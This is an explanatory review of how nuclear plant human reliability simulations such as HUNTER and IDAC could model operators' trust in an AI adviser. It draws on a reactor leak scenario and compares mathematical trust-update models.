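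In asynchronous coupling, the operator model and the plant model run separately and exchange information only at the beginning or end of a run. Earlier versions of HUNTER worked this way with RELAP5-3D, a detailed model of heat and water flow in a reactor. For instance, an analyst might estimate that operators take one to five minutes to respond to a plant condition, then feed that range into the plant model.

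Simulating the operator and the plant separately misses how delays build up for slow operators. As the minutes pass, the plant deteriorates and more alarms sound, which raises stress, slows decisions and delays the response further. In separate simulations, a five-minute response stays at five minutes however bad the plant gets. Response times measured on real crews would already include some of this effect, but only for the plant conditions those crews faced.

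With synchronous coupling, the models exchange information at every step. Boring, Lew and colleagues (2023) point out in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coupling in the HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Framework* that a training simulator works this way, because an operator's input at any moment can change the rest of the run. In the leak, each run would therefore show whether the operator learns of the third mistake before the fourth recommendation arrives, so the analyst would not need to estimate that probability separately.

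Version 3.0 also lets the virtual operator monitor the plant while working through a procedure, for example to keep the reactor below 750°F during startup. In the leak, this could let the operator notice a falling water level between recommendations. The monitoring is crude, however, because the software compares one parameter with a threshold, while real operators consider several parameters and how fast they are changing.

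### When HUNTER is worth using

The developers see little value in using HUNTER for familiar tasks that existing methods handle well. They recommend it for complex scenarios that are hard to fit on a worksheet, for what-if questions, for new technology or procedures in the control room, and for measures other than error, such as how long a task takes. A series of recommendations from an AI adviser is a good candidate for HUNTER on most of these grounds.

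Setting up a simulation also takes more work than filling in a worksheet. Boring and colleagues accept that analysts may need a simpler model for an urgent analysis after an incident or for an action that contributes little to plant risk. They note that less is known about how people perform in novel situations. Analysts therefore have the least data for setting HUNTER's parameters when they study new technology, which is where HUNTER is most attractive.

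HUNTER began in 2016 as a framework that linked separate methods. Version 2.0 (2022) was the first standalone program, and version 2.1 connected it to Rancor. In 2023 the developers built a reduced form of HUNTER into EMRALD, the laboratory's software for dynamic PRA. Version 2.2 added the effects of moving around the plant and a tool for finding error-prone steps in new procedures.

HUNTER version 3.0, released in September 2024, is packaged with Rancor and appears to be the latest numbered version. Boring, Lew and colleagues (2025) presented the same combination at a conference in June 2025. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's *Human Reliability Analysis* page lists plans to link HUNTER to full-scope simulators and to use AI to simplify HUNTER analyses. That AI would help the analyst rather than advise the virtual operator.

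### Influences that arrive late or outlast their cause

On a worksheet, high stress takes full effect as soon as a task starts and disappears when the task ends. To correct this, Boring proposed in 2015 adding "lag", which means that an influence takes time to affect performance, and "linger", which means that it continues after its cause has gone. With these effects, an analyst can model how stress left over from one task affects the next instead of choosing a dependence level.

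Park and colleagues built both effects into HUNTER's stress factor. Stress rises for up to 60 minutes during a task, then fades exponentially and returns to normal 180 minutes after the task ends. The values in their worked example fit the formula

*f* = 1 + (*K* − 1) × ln *t* / ln 3600,

where *K* is the full multiplier and *t* is the time in seconds since the task began. The rise is steepest at the start, and half of it happens in the first minute.

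The example has two overlapping tasks, each with a full stress multiplier of 2. The first lasts 200 seconds, so its multiplier reaches only 1.65. When it ends, the second task has been running for 50 seconds and its multiplier is about 1.48. The software multiplies the two to get a combined multiplier of 2.4, which is more than either task could produce alone. As stress from the first task fades, it continues to affect the second.

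The evidence for these times is indirect because it comes from studies that did not measure operator errors. Park and colleagues took the 60-minute rise from a study of cortisol secretion in healthy people, and the 180-minute fade from a study of how a related hormone, corticosterone, affects reproduction.

Linger is still the closest thing in HUNTER to a lasting loss of trust. SPAR-H guidance breaks the link between the third and fourth recommendations once the operator discovers the mistake. A lingering factor could instead carry the effect of the bad experience forward, at nearly full strength if only a few minutes have passed.

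Linger would be a poor substitute for trust, though. It fades with elapsed time, so an hour with ten good recommendations from the adviser would have the same effect as an hour with none. Park and colleagues also apply lag and linger only to multipliers that make performance worse, so a run of good advice would have no lasting effect unless the analyst represented it as something harmful.

A multiplier also changes both kinds of error in the same direction. In the earlier invented example, the operator rejects 4% of right advice and follows 50% of wrong advice. A lingering multiplier of 2 would raise the rejection rate for right advice to about 8%, which is plausible for someone who has just lost trust in the adviser. But it would also raise the rate of following wrong advice to 67%, even with SPAR-H's correction for high probabilities, making the operator more likely to follow wrong advice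 after catching the adviser in a mistake.

In 2016, Boring and colleagues also described a "memory" effect, which smooths a PSF by averaging its current and past values. This is closer to how trust might build up over several experiences, but HUNTER doesn't keep the record of the adviser's performance that it would need to average.

### Where trust is missing

None of the eight PSFs in the individual module is trust. Overconfidence comes under fitness for duty, as it does in SPAR-H, but Park and colleagues found few studies of anything in that category except fatigue, so their dynamic version of the factor models only fatigue. Version 3.0 describes the operator by type, such as novice or expert, and by current state, such as time on shift, but this description doesn't include what the operator thinks of an adviser.

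The environment module is more suitable as it stands. Rancor stores the true water level in a steam generator separately from the displayed level, and an analyst can insert a false signal, a feature intended for cybersecurity tests. This could reproduce the kind of misleading instrument that causes the third recommendation. Rancor 1.8 also included a simple automated support system, which researchers used to study how one human error leads to another. To simulate the leak, a programmer would need to add an adviser that reads the displayed values and issues recommendations.

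The largest gap is in the task module. In the module's simplest form, PSFs can affect how quickly and accurately the virtual operator works, but the operator does not deviate from the script. The 2022 software had a place for a decision-making component, but the developers left it switched off because they had not yet built the component. The decision primitives supply a duration and an error rate but do not choose between options, so they don't fill the gap.

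If the analyst wrote a step to cut back the injection whenever the adviser recommended it, the virtual operator would obey every time, apart from random errors, whether the adviser had previously been right twice or wrong twice. Modeling the decision to accept or reject advice therefore requires a new kind of step. Its inputs would include the recommendation, the instrument readings, and the operator's trust and self-confidence, and its output would be a choice that the plant model could use.

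HUNTER's modular design allows such an addition. Its developers expect some users to connect more detailed models of decision-making, but have been reluctant to include one by default. Ulrich and colleagues considered letting a cognitive model drive the operator's responses, but feared that it would make the simulation too cumbersome for wide use.

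## IDAC: a simulated crew whose mental state changes

IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in Crew context) is built around the kind of cognitive model that HUNTER leaves out. Chang and Mosleh (2007) describe it in a five-paper series, *Cognitive modeling and dynamic probabilistic simulation of operating crew response*. IDAC's simulated operators follow procedures, but they also have scores for stress, workload, confidence and much else. The program recalculates many of these scores as an accident unfolds.

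Chang and Mosleh divide the crew into three types of operator: decision maker, action taker and consultant. IDAC uses a human cognitive model for every crew member, so an AI adviser in the consultant's role, which seems the closest fit, would be subject to simulated stress and fatigue.

### Fifty factors in eleven groups

Each operator repeats a three-phase cycle. In the information phase, the operator takes in readings, alarms and messages. In the decision phase, the operator diagnoses the situation and chooses a response. In the action phase, the operator carries out that response, which changes the plant and its readings, and the cycle begins again. The series' third paper gives rules for each phase, and Chang and Mosleh include a simple method for calculating the probabilities of alternative behaviours in a given situation. For the third recommendation in the leak, the alternatives might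 be to cut back the injection, refuse, or check another instrument first.

The operator's behaviour in IDAC depends on fifty performance influencing factors (IDAC's name for PSFs), compared with eight in SPAR-H. A program needs narrow factors with exact definitions, whereas an analyst with a worksheet can judge how a broad factor such as "interface" applies to the case.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
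| Cognitive modes and tendencies | Attention, alertness, bias |
| Emotional arousal | Stress from pressure, conflict, frustration or uncertainty |
| Strains and feelings | Lack of time, task load, confidence in performance |
| Perception and appraisal | Familiarity of the situation, available resources, felt responsibility |
| Intrinsic characteristics | Self-confidence, problem-solving style, morale |
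| Memorized information | Knowledge, skills, recent diagnoses and their results |
| Physical factors | Fatigue, physical abilities |
| Team-related factors | Cohesion, communication, leadership |
| Organizational factors | Procedures, tools, interface, safety culture |
| Environmental factors | Fire, blocked access |
| Conditioning events | Hidden faults that exist before the accident |

The first five groups make up the operator's mental state. The narrower definitions let the program distinguish influences that a worksheet would combine. For example, pressure leads an operator to put in more effort, while uncertainty leads the operator to look for more information. An analyst using SPAR-H would rate both as "high" stress and double the HEP. In IDAC, an operator whose water-level instruments disagree might look for another reading, which could reveal that the adviser is wrong.

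### How mental state changes from step to step

The simulation advances in short, equal time steps. Within each step, effects pass in one direction through the operator's mental state. For example, if a low-level alarm sounds during the leak, the operator judges the plant to be closer to failure and feels short of time. This raises pressure stress, which impairs the operator's attention.

Poorer attention affects what the operator notices only from the next time step. Mental state can also affect itself through the plant. For example, a stressed operator turns the wrong control, and the resulting alarm adds to the stress one step later. Because influence runs only one way within a step, the program can calculate stress and attention in order instead of solving for both together. Chang and Mosleh consider this the most realistic arrangement as well as the simpler one. A later version of the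 software uses steps of a second or less, so the delay should rarely matter.

Most factors have a score from 0 to 10. The analyst sets some scores directly, such as the quality of procedures, and the program calculates others from the factors that influence them:

Score = (*G*<sub>1</sub><sup>*u*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *G*<sub>2</sub><sup>*u*<sub>2</sub></sup> × …) × *AF*

Each *G* is one strong influence or a weighted average of several, and the exponents *u* add up to 1. Because the terms multiply, a *G* of zero makes the whole score zero. Weaker influences enter only through the adjustment factor:

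*AF* = (1 − *a*) + 0.2 × *a* × *A*

Here *A* is the weighted average of the weaker influences, and *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much they matter. These influences can lower or raise the score by at most a fraction *a*.

Time-constraint load is the feeling of having too little time. Its one strong influence is how close the plant seems to failure. The weaker influences are the number, rate and importance of alarms, and any shortage of problem-solving resources, familiarity or self-confidence. In an invented example, the strong influence scores 6, *a* is 0.3 and *A* is 5, so *AF* is 1 and the load is 6. The operator then loses faith in a decision aid, and the score for problem-solving resources falls from 8 to 2. If the six weaker influences have equal weight, *A* rises to 6, *AF* to 1.06 and the load to 6.36. The operator feels slightly more rushed, but the load doesn't show whether the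 operator will follow the aid next time.

Chang and Mosleh based the links between factors on psychological research, simulator exercises, event analysis and expert opinion. They present the equation for time-constraint load as an example, and were still working on how to assign the scores when they published it. The model's structure therefore has more support than the numbers it produces.

### Joining the crew to a plant

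The Accident Dynamics Simulator (ADS) connects the crew to a plant model. In the last paper of the series, Chang and Mosleh demonstrated ADS with a simpler version of IDAC than the one in the first four papers. *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance* (Coyne, 2009) further developed the combined software, ADS-IDAC. Coyne's simulated crew has a decision maker, who sets goals and directs the procedures, and an action taker, who operates the controls. RELAP5 simulates the plant. The crew interacts with the plant through a simulated control panel with more than 180 indicators, 70 alarms and 75 controls.

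The program updates the crew every half second to a second, and the plant model takes many smaller steps in between. At each update, the program:

1. triggers any equipment failures that are due and updates the panel;
2. carries out the control actions that the crew chose at the previous update;
3. lets each operator take in information and make decisions;
4. saves any new branches and checks whether to end the sequence.

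The operators see only what the panel displays, and they can miss or misread some of that. Each operator regularly scans a limited list of items, whose maximum length is

*N* = *N*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *g*<sub>1</sub> × *L*) × (1 − *g*<sub>2</sub> × *C*).

*N*<sub>0</sub> is the operator's normal limit, *L* is the information load and *C* is how critical the plant's condition seems. The constants *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are below 0.1. If the normal limit is 30, both constants are 0.05, and *L* and *C* are both 6, the operator can scan about 15 items.

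When the list is too long, the program removes the items with the lowest priority, and an item loses priority if it seems irrelevant to the operator's current view of the plant. An operator who accepts the adviser's claim that the reactor is nearly full has less reason to watch for signs that it is short of water. Following one wrong recommendation could therefore delay both the discovery that it was wrong and any resulting loss of trust.

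### A tree of possible accidents

Unlike HUNTER, which repeats a simulation many times with different random draws, ADS-IDAC splits one simulation into branches. When a pump could start or fail, for instance, the program saves the state of the plant and crew and continues a separate sequence for each possibility. Sequences also branch when operators could act quickly or slowly, choose different control settings, or skip a step. The result is a discrete dynamic event tree, in which the simulation determines when each branch occurs and what the plant does next. In an ordinary event tree, the analyst sets the order of events beforehand.

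*Discrete Dynamic Event Tree Uncertainty Quantification* (Diaconeasa and Mosleh, 2018) gives an example that starts when a steam generator tube and the main steam line break at the same time. Hot reactor water flows through the generator's tubes and boils the water around them, so a broken tube lets radioactive water into the steam system. The crew must identify the damaged generator and isolate it. Radiation readings would normally reveal the broken tube, but here they have failed, and the early symptoms resemble those of a steam line break alone.

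In one branch, the reactor shuts down, the main steam isolation valves close, and high-pressure water injection starts. The crew works through the emergency procedure for diagnosis. At step 19, where crews would normally recognise a broken tube, there is no radiation signal, so the crew carries on. At step 21, the crew recognises the fault from the water level in the steam generator. It then changes to the procedure for a broken tube and isolates the generator.

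The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its branches, each given what came before. Diaconeasa and Mosleh multiply the probabilities for both operators from the start of injection to the isolation of the generator and get 87.82%. The remaining 12% covers every departure from this path. If some of those departures also end with the generator isolated, the HEP is lower than 12%. They also give an uncertainty range with a lower bound of 82.69%, but they take the variance from the estimates of other HRA methods, so the range does not measure how accurate the simulation is.

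Suppose the crew also had an AI adviser that relied on the failed radiation readings and diagnosed only a steam line break. At step 21, the crew would have to choose between the adviser's diagnosis and what the water level indicated. If half of crews accepted the adviser's diagnosis, the probability of this successful path would fall to about 44%. The proportion of crews accepting it would depend partly on how the adviser had performed earlier. Since ADS-IDAC already saves each operator's state at every branch, it could also save the operator's level of trust in the adviser. Two sequences could then reach the same recommendation with different levels of trust.

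The drawback is that the number of sequences grows exponentially. If each of the four recommendations in the leak has four possible outcomes, there are 256 sequences. With three possible response times for each recommendation, there are 20,736. ADS-IDAC can end a sequence when its probability falls below a cutoff, but the combined probability of the discarded sequences can be significant. Discarding 500 sequences with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each removes 0.5% of the total probability, which is large compared with many HEPs.

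A dynamic event tree also changes what counts as an error. Coyne judges actions by whether they leave the plant in a worse state, so the analyst does not have to list the wrong actions beforehand. Reducing the injection would be an error in a sequence where the core loses water, but perhaps not in one where the operator restores the flow within a minute.

### The factors closest to trust

None of the fifty factors is called trust, though several cover part of it. Only the definition of the operator's perception of problem-solving resources mentions decision aids, along with teammates, procedures and remote technical support. An operator who distrusted an aid would presumably count it as a smaller resource. But Chang and Mosleh make outside resources depend on team coordination, planning and communication, and don't mention how often an aid has been right. The factor also combines all resources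 into one score, so an operator with a poor adviser and an excellent colleague could have the same score as one with the reverse.

In IDAC, self-confidence is the operator's view of their overall problem-solving knowledge and skill, and an analyst can estimate it from years of experience. This is broader than confidence in doing one particular task without the machine. IDAC partly accounts for this difference with a separate factor for how familiar the situation seems, which would distinguish an operator who has practised responding to the leak from an equally senior colleague who has not.

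Two other factors change with the plant's behaviour. The first combines the plant responses that confirm or contradict what the operator expected. It feeds into the second, confidence in performance, which is the feeling that a task is on track. In the following two cases from the leak, both scores behave much as trust would. They rise after the first recommendation, when the water level recovers as expected. They fall if the operator follows the adviser's third recommendation to cut back the injection and the level drops.

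Confidence in performance and trust in the adviser move in opposite directions when the operator rejects bad advice. Suppose the operator ignores the third recommendation, keeps the water flowing, and sees the level hold steady as expected. The operator was right, so confidence in performance rises, while trust in the adviser should fall. To model this, the program has to record who proposed what. IDAC could store this information in its memory of recent diagnoses, actions and results, which can range from a simple record of success or failure to a detailed history.

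Bias could represent the effects of too much trust. In IDAC, it means pursuing a goal confidently despite contradictory evidence. An outside source, such as a manager or "a recognized authority", can cause it. An operator who regarded the adviser as an authority might keep the injection low even as other instruments showed the water level falling. This describes over-reliance well, but the factor definitions include no rule for how an adviser gains or loses that authority.

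### An instruction or a colleague's advice?

IDAC has nine strategies for solving a problem. Chang and Mosleh give each one example scores for its complexity, meaning the mental effort it takes, and for how responsible the operator feels for the decision:

| Strategy | What the operator does | Complexity | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow oral instruction | Does what a supervisor or colleague orders | 2 | 1 |
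| Follow written procedure | Carries out written steps | 3 | 1 |
| Instinctive response | Takes an immediate, trained action | 1 | 2 |
| Ask for advice | Seeks agreement before deciding | 6 | 4 |
| Limited reasoning | Combines a procedure with reasoning | 5 | 5 |
| Wait and monitor | Watches until more information arrives | 6 | 5 |
| Inductive and deductive reasoning | Works the problem out from knowledge | 8 | 6 |
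| Direct matching | Jumps to a diagnosis that fits | 1 | 8 |
| Trial and error | Acts to see what happens | 9 | 9 |

An operator who follows a supervisor's order feels little responsibility because the supervisor made the decision. An AI adviser would normally lack that authority, and the operator could refuse its recommendation. Responsibility would therefore stay mostly with the operator, as it does after advice from a colleague. But reading a recommendation on a screen takes very little effort, unlike reaching agreement with colleagues. A reasonable first guess for AI advice would be a responsibility score of 4, as for asking advice, and a complexity score of 2, as for an oral instruction.

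Those scores make following the advice attractive even to an operator who doubts it. Rejecting it may mean working the problem out from knowledge, which scores 8 for complexity and 6 for responsibility. Chang and Mosleh note that some people prefer to pass high-stakes decisions to others to avoid responsibility for a major loss. Such an operator might follow the third recommendation because it is quick and easy to defend afterwards, while trusting it little. This is only a hypothesis, since the scores are examples and have nothing to do with AI.

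Plant policy could change the comparison. AI advice would become more like a written procedure if operators had to justify every rejection in writing, and operators would feel more responsible if managers blamed them for following bad advice. An analyst who attributed every change in reliance to trust would miss both effects.

### Later versions

Coyne's software has only four strategies: waiting and monitoring, instinctive response, following written procedures, and knowledge-based reasoning. It has no strategy for following an oral instruction or asking for advice. The decision maker's orders go into a queue, and the action taker carries them out. If a programmer put the adviser's recommendations into that queue, the crew would follow them as automatically as HUNTER's virtual operator follows a script.

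What Coyne calls mental beliefs offer a better way to represent trust in IDAC. A mental belief is a conclusion that an operator reaches when the available information matches certain conditions, and it can trigger further actions. For example, an operator who knows that a backup feedwater pump is running and sees a low level in a steam generator concludes that the generator needs more water, then opens a valve slightly. A programmer could add the belief that the adviser has made a mistake. This belief would activate if the water level dropped soon after the operator cut back the injection, and the operator would then check a second instrument before accepting more advice. This would represent trust crudely, but it would not require a new kind of factor.

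*Dynamic Behavior of Operating Crew in Complex Systems* (Azarkhil, 2013) extended IDAC's treatment of teams by modelling leadership, cohesion, coordination and communication, and how crews detect, point out and correct errors. Its simulations compared different crews, including some with a bad supervisor, on a simplified steam plant. The same processes would affect how crews respond to AI advice. An action taker who spots a bad recommendation still has to tell the decision maker, who may trust the AI more than the colleague. A model with one operator and one trust state would leave out that disagreement.

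More recent versions also have a reasoning module for when operators rely on their own knowledge. According to UCLA's *ADS-IDAC Overview*, the module simulates operators with limited attention who connect separate pieces of information into a picture of the plant and diagnose the accident. This would help simulate advice because operators can sometimes judge a recommendation on its merits. In the leak, an operator who works out why two instruments disagree may reject the third recommendation however much they trust the adviser. Mosleh's group has since studied trust directly, in the 2026 simulator experiment with drivers by Correa-Jullian and colleagues.

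### Learning during an event

Chang and Mosleh designed IDAC for accidents lasting up to a few hours and left out factors that take longer to have an effect, including learning. This is sensible for engineering knowledge, since operators are unlikely to learn much reactor physics in that time. But trust in an adviser may change after one bad recommendation, so the short duration does not justify keeping it fixed.

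Coyne discusses a similar kind of learning with nuisance alarms, which sound during maintenance or because of faulty equipment. An operator who expects false alarms may need stronger evidence before taking an alarm seriously, and may need time to relearn the old threshold when the maintenance ends. Coyne sees "cutoff reinforcement learning", in which people adjust such a threshold through repeated experience, as a useful basis for simulating how operators filter information. In the software itself, the filtering Coyne describes comes from skipped steps, limited attention and distortions that the analyst sets beforehand. The analyst can make an instrument stick or read too high, which is enough to reproduce the misleading reading in the leak.

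The psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on cues, which Coyne also discusses, comes closer to describing trust in an adviser. A cue is information about something a person cannot observe directly, and its ecological validity is the chance that it indicates the right answer. People rely on their own estimate of that chance. If a recommendation is a cue, its ecological validity is the adviser's reliability, the operator's estimate is the belief behind their trust, and any gap between the two is a calibration failure.

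Experience narrows the gap only slowly. If an adviser is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, about one operator in seven will see it get at least nine of its first ten recommendations right. Those operators would have good reason to trust it too much. After 100 recommendations, almost none would have seen it succeed 90% of the time. The operator gets only four recommendations during the leak, so their trust at that point will also depend heavily on what they believed about the adviser beforehand.

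## Equations for how trust grows and falls

A trust state needs an update rule, the equation that changes it after each experience with the adviser. Researchers have proposed such rules since the early 1990s, mostly for trust in automatic controllers, drones and alarms. The rules differ in how much a mistake lowers trust and how quickly good advice restores it, and both matter for the fourth recommendation in the leak.

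### A time series from a juice plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published an early update rule in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the fitted equation, which with rounded coefficients is

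*T*<sub>t</sub> = 0.57 *T*<sub>t−1</sub> + 0.062 *P*<sub>t</sub> − 0.013 *P*<sub>t−1</sub> − 0.74 *F*<sub>t</sub> + 0.296 *F*<sub>t−1</sub>

*T* is trust and *P* is the system's performance as a percentage of the best possible. *F* is the size of a fault, coded as 0 for no fault and from 1 (a control setting that is off by 15%) to 4 (off by 35%). The subscript *t* means the current trial and *t*−1 the previous one.

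If performance stays at 80 with no faults, trust settles at 9.1. A fault of size 4 that lasts for one trial and leaves performance unchanged cuts trust to 6.2. Trust then recovers to 8.6 on the next trial and 8.8 on the one after. If the fault continues, trust falls to 6.2, 5.7 and 5.4 over the first three trials and approaches 5.0. This fits the finding in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

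The coefficient 0.57 sets how quickly earlier trust fades. After five trials, only 6% of the starting level remains, so the equation soon gives the same trust to a person who has used the machine happily for a year and one who has just started using it. Faults have their own term, so a failure can lower trust more than the drop in performance alone would. But a fault lowers trust by the same 0.74 points per size code whether trust is high or low. The equation also doesn't keep trust within the scale, and perfect performance would eventually raise it to 11.4 out of 10.

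Raeth and Reising adapted the equation for fighter pilots with decision aids. They replaced the values from the previous trial with weighted averages over many past moments. Going back in time, the weights fall gradually for an experienced pilot and steeply for an inexperienced one. Moray had told them that looking back even two trials did not improve the fit to the original data, but they included the longer history because their reading of the literature, rather than pilots' ratings, suggested that pilots in danger would need it.

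An analyst who wants to use the equation for advice has to translate its inputs, because a wrong recommendation is different from a 35% error in a pump setting. The analyst can't tell from the coefficients which fault code to assign to a wrong recommendation.

A recent descendant treats good and bad performance differently. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use

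*T*<sub>k+1</sub> = *A* *T*<sub>k</sub> + *B* *P*<sub>k</sub> + *G* *w*

where *w* stands for conditions that stay constant during a session. The coefficients *A*, *B* and *G* switch to a second set of values when performance falls below a threshold. Take trust on a scale from 0 to 1, ignore *w*, and suppose *A* is 0.95 and *B* is 0.05 after good performance (*P* = 1), but *A* is 0.7 after bad performance (*P* = 0). Trust of 0.80 then rises to 0.81 after a success and drops to 0.56 after a failure, and the next success only brings it back to 0.58. Near the ends of the scale, a further switch weakens the effect of performance and pushes trust back towards the middle range, which largely cures the problem of impossible values.

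Williams and colleagues fitted the model to data from 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. They also made the model update only when performance changed noticeably, because a supervisor does not watch the machine all the time.

### Experience, accumulated trust and expectation

In the juice-plant equation, a person's original opinion of the machine disappears within a few trials. Hu, Akash and colleagues (2019), in *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions*, describe trust as a function of the latest experience, the trust built up so far and a standing expectation. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give the equations of a 2017 forerunner with the same three components:

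*T*<sub>n+1</sub> = *T*<sub>n</sub> + *a*<sub>e</sub>(*E*<sub>n</sub> − *T*<sub>n</sub>) + *a*<sub>c</sub>(*C*<sub>n</sub> − *T*<sub>n</sub>) + *a*<sub>b</sub>(*B* − *T*<sub>n</sub>)

*C*<sub>n+1</sub> = (1 − *g*) *C*<sub>n</sub> + *g* *T*<sub>n</sub>

*E* is the latest experience, which can be 1 for right advice and 0 for wrong advice. *C* is accumulated trust, a running average of past trust in which *g* sets how fast older levels fade. *B* is the expectation the person brings to the session, and it stays fixed. The three *a* parameters set how strongly trust moves towards each of these values.

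Suppose *a*<sub>e</sub> = 0.15, *a*<sub>c</sub> = 0.10, *a*<sub>b</sub> = 0.05 and *g* = 0.2, and trust, accumulated trust and expectation all start at 0.60. The first correct recommendation raises trust by 0.15 × 0.40, to 0.66. After the second, the experience term adds 0.051 and the other two terms together subtract 0.009, so trust rises to 0.70.

The expectation always influences trust, so even with an adviser that is always right, trust in this example levels off at (0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.20 = 0.90. The model has no separate parameter for failures. A failure hurts more than a success helps only when trust is above 0.5, because trust then has further to fall than to rise.

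Hu and colleagues estimated their parameters from two experiments with 581 and 333 participants. They designed the second to separate misses, in which the machine fails to report something, from false alarms. American participants had lower trust than Indian participants and reacted more strongly to misses. An automated adviser in a control room can make both mistakes, by failing to report a leak or by recommending an unnecessary action, so a single value of 0 for "wrong" may be too coarse.

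### Counting successes and failures

The Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, such as the chance that the next recommendation will be right. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use it to turn trust into a weighted count. Two totals, *α* for good experience and *β* for bad, start at *α*<sub>0</sub> and *β*<sub>0</sub>. Each success adds *w*<sub>s</sub> to *α*, each failure adds *w*<sub>f</sub> to *β*, and the predicted trust is

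*T* = *α* / (*α* + *β*).

The ratio of the starting totals sets the initial trust, and the larger the totals are, the less each new success or failure changes it. Totals of 3 and 2 give a starting trust of 0.60, and so do totals of 300 and 200. If both weights are 1, one failure lowers trust to 0.50 for a person with the smaller totals and to 0.599 for a person with the larger ones.

A failure reduces trust by *w*<sub>f</sub>*T* / (*α* + *β* + *w*<sub>f</sub>), while a success raises it by *w*<sub>s</sub>(1 − *T*) / (*α* + *β* + *w*<sub>s</sub>). A failure can therefore have a larger effect than a success because its weight is larger or because trust is already high. Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who watched for threats with the help of simulated drones that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For most of them, *w*<sub>f</sub> was larger than *w*<sub>s</sub>.

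If the machine is right with probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

*r* *w*<sub>s</sub> / (*r* *w*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *r*) *w*<sub>f</sub>).

In an illustration, Guo and Yang give successes a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50. With these weights, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78. If a trust of 0.78 means expecting the machine to be right 78% of the time, a person who gives failures extra weight would permanently underestimate its reliability.

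The count gives old and recent experiences equal weight, so a mistake from the first day matters as much as one from a minute ago. As the totals grow, however, each new experience changes trust less.

### One history, two curves

Fading and counting models give different results when they process the same history. In the table below, the adviser is right twice, wrong once, right four times and wrong again, and the operator learns each result immediately. The experience model uses the parameters given above. The Beta model uses *α*<sub>0</sub> = 3.3, *β*<sub>0</sub> = 2.2, *w*<sub>s</sub> = 1 and *w*<sub>f</sub> = 1.6, chosen so that the two curves nearly coincide up to the first mistake.

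| Recommendation | Experience model | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1, right | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2, right | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 3, wrong | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4, right | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 5, right | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 6, right | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 7, right | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 8, wrong | 0.62 | 0.63 |

In both models, trust falls by 0.12 after the first mistake. After the second, it falls by 0.13 in the experience model but only 0.08 in the Beta model. The loss is larger in the experience model because trust has risen higher by then. It is smaller in the Beta model because the mistake is the eighth result and the seven earlier ones reduce its weight. The models would be hard to distinguish using data from an event as short as the leak, yet they make opposite predictions about whether a practised user loses more trust after a mistake than a new user does.

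The Beta and experience models also differ in whether the order of events affects trust, which matters to an analyst who sorts histories for a worksheet. After two good recommendations and one mistake, the Beta model gives a trust of 0.58 regardless of when the mistake occurs. The experience model gives 0.66 when the mistake comes first, 0.63 when it comes in the middle and 0.58 when it comes last.

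### Remembered cases

Instance-based models store individual experiences instead of keeping a running total, and compute expectations from the experiences retrieved from memory. *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-Automation Teaming* (Dong, Fang and colleagues, 2022) presents such a model for dispatchers of driverless metro trains, whose decision support system advises them on whether an abnormal signal is dangerous. The system can raise false alarms and miss real dangers.

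Each stored instance records the situation (whether the system gave a warning, and the possible reward and penalty), the decision to trust or distrust, and the resulting score. The ease of recalling instance *i* is its activation,

*A*<sub>i</sub> = ln(Σ *t*<sub>j</sub><sup>−*d*</sup>) + noise,

where *t*<sub>j</sub> is the time since the *j*th occurrence of that instance and *d* is the decay rate. Dong and colleagues set *d* to 0.5, the default in ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and thinking. The probability of recalling an instance is proportional to *e*<sup>*A*</sup>. Without noise, a single experience therefore has a weight of 1/√*t*, and one from four minutes ago counts half as much as one from a minute ago.

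The expected score for trusting the system is the weighted average of the remembered scores. The model calculates the same average for distrusting it and chooses the option with the higher average. Suppose an operator followed correct advice 20 and 15 minutes ago, scoring 10 points each time, and wrong advice 4 minutes ago, losing 10. The weights are 0.22, 0.26 and 0.50, and the expected score for trusting the system is −0.2, because the recent mistake slightly outweighs the two older successes.

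If an hour then passes without any advice, the weights become 0.112, 0.115 and 0.125, and the expected score rises to 2.9. It rises because the mistake is no longer much fresher in memory than the successes, even though the operator has learned nothing new. The experience and Beta models cannot produce this recovery because they change only when the adviser does something.

Past situations that differ from the present one count for less. With the default settings, a complete mismatch on one feature cuts an instance's weight to 37%. If an analyst added the kind of advice as a feature, a bad recommendation about a pump would do limited damage to trust in advice about emergency injection. Failures get no special weight, so they reduce trust more only when the penalty is large. That suits safety work, where the harm from following bad advice can far exceed the benefit of following good advice.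 To set a starting level of trust, the analyst would have to give the virtual operator memories before the event begins.

Dong and colleagues took most of their parameters from ACT-R's defaults. They had not yet run the experiment to test whether the model describes professional dispatchers.

### Rules for AI assistants

Most recent rules for AI assistants simplify the older ones. *Adjust for Trust* tries a smoothing rule on a scale from −1 to 1:

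*T*<sub>t</sub> = *r* × (2*a*<sub>t</sub> − 1) + (1 − *r*) × *T*<sub>t−1</sub>

Here *a* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how much the latest result matters. Trust starts at 0. A second version multiplies the new term by the AI's stated confidence. With *r* = 0.2 and trust at 0.40, a mistake made with 95% confidence reduces trust to 0.13, while one made with 55% confidence reduces it to 0.21. This is useful for language models, which can state wrong answers with high confidence. The same work also includes simpler estimates, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five answers, and a regression that predicts the change in trust after each answer.

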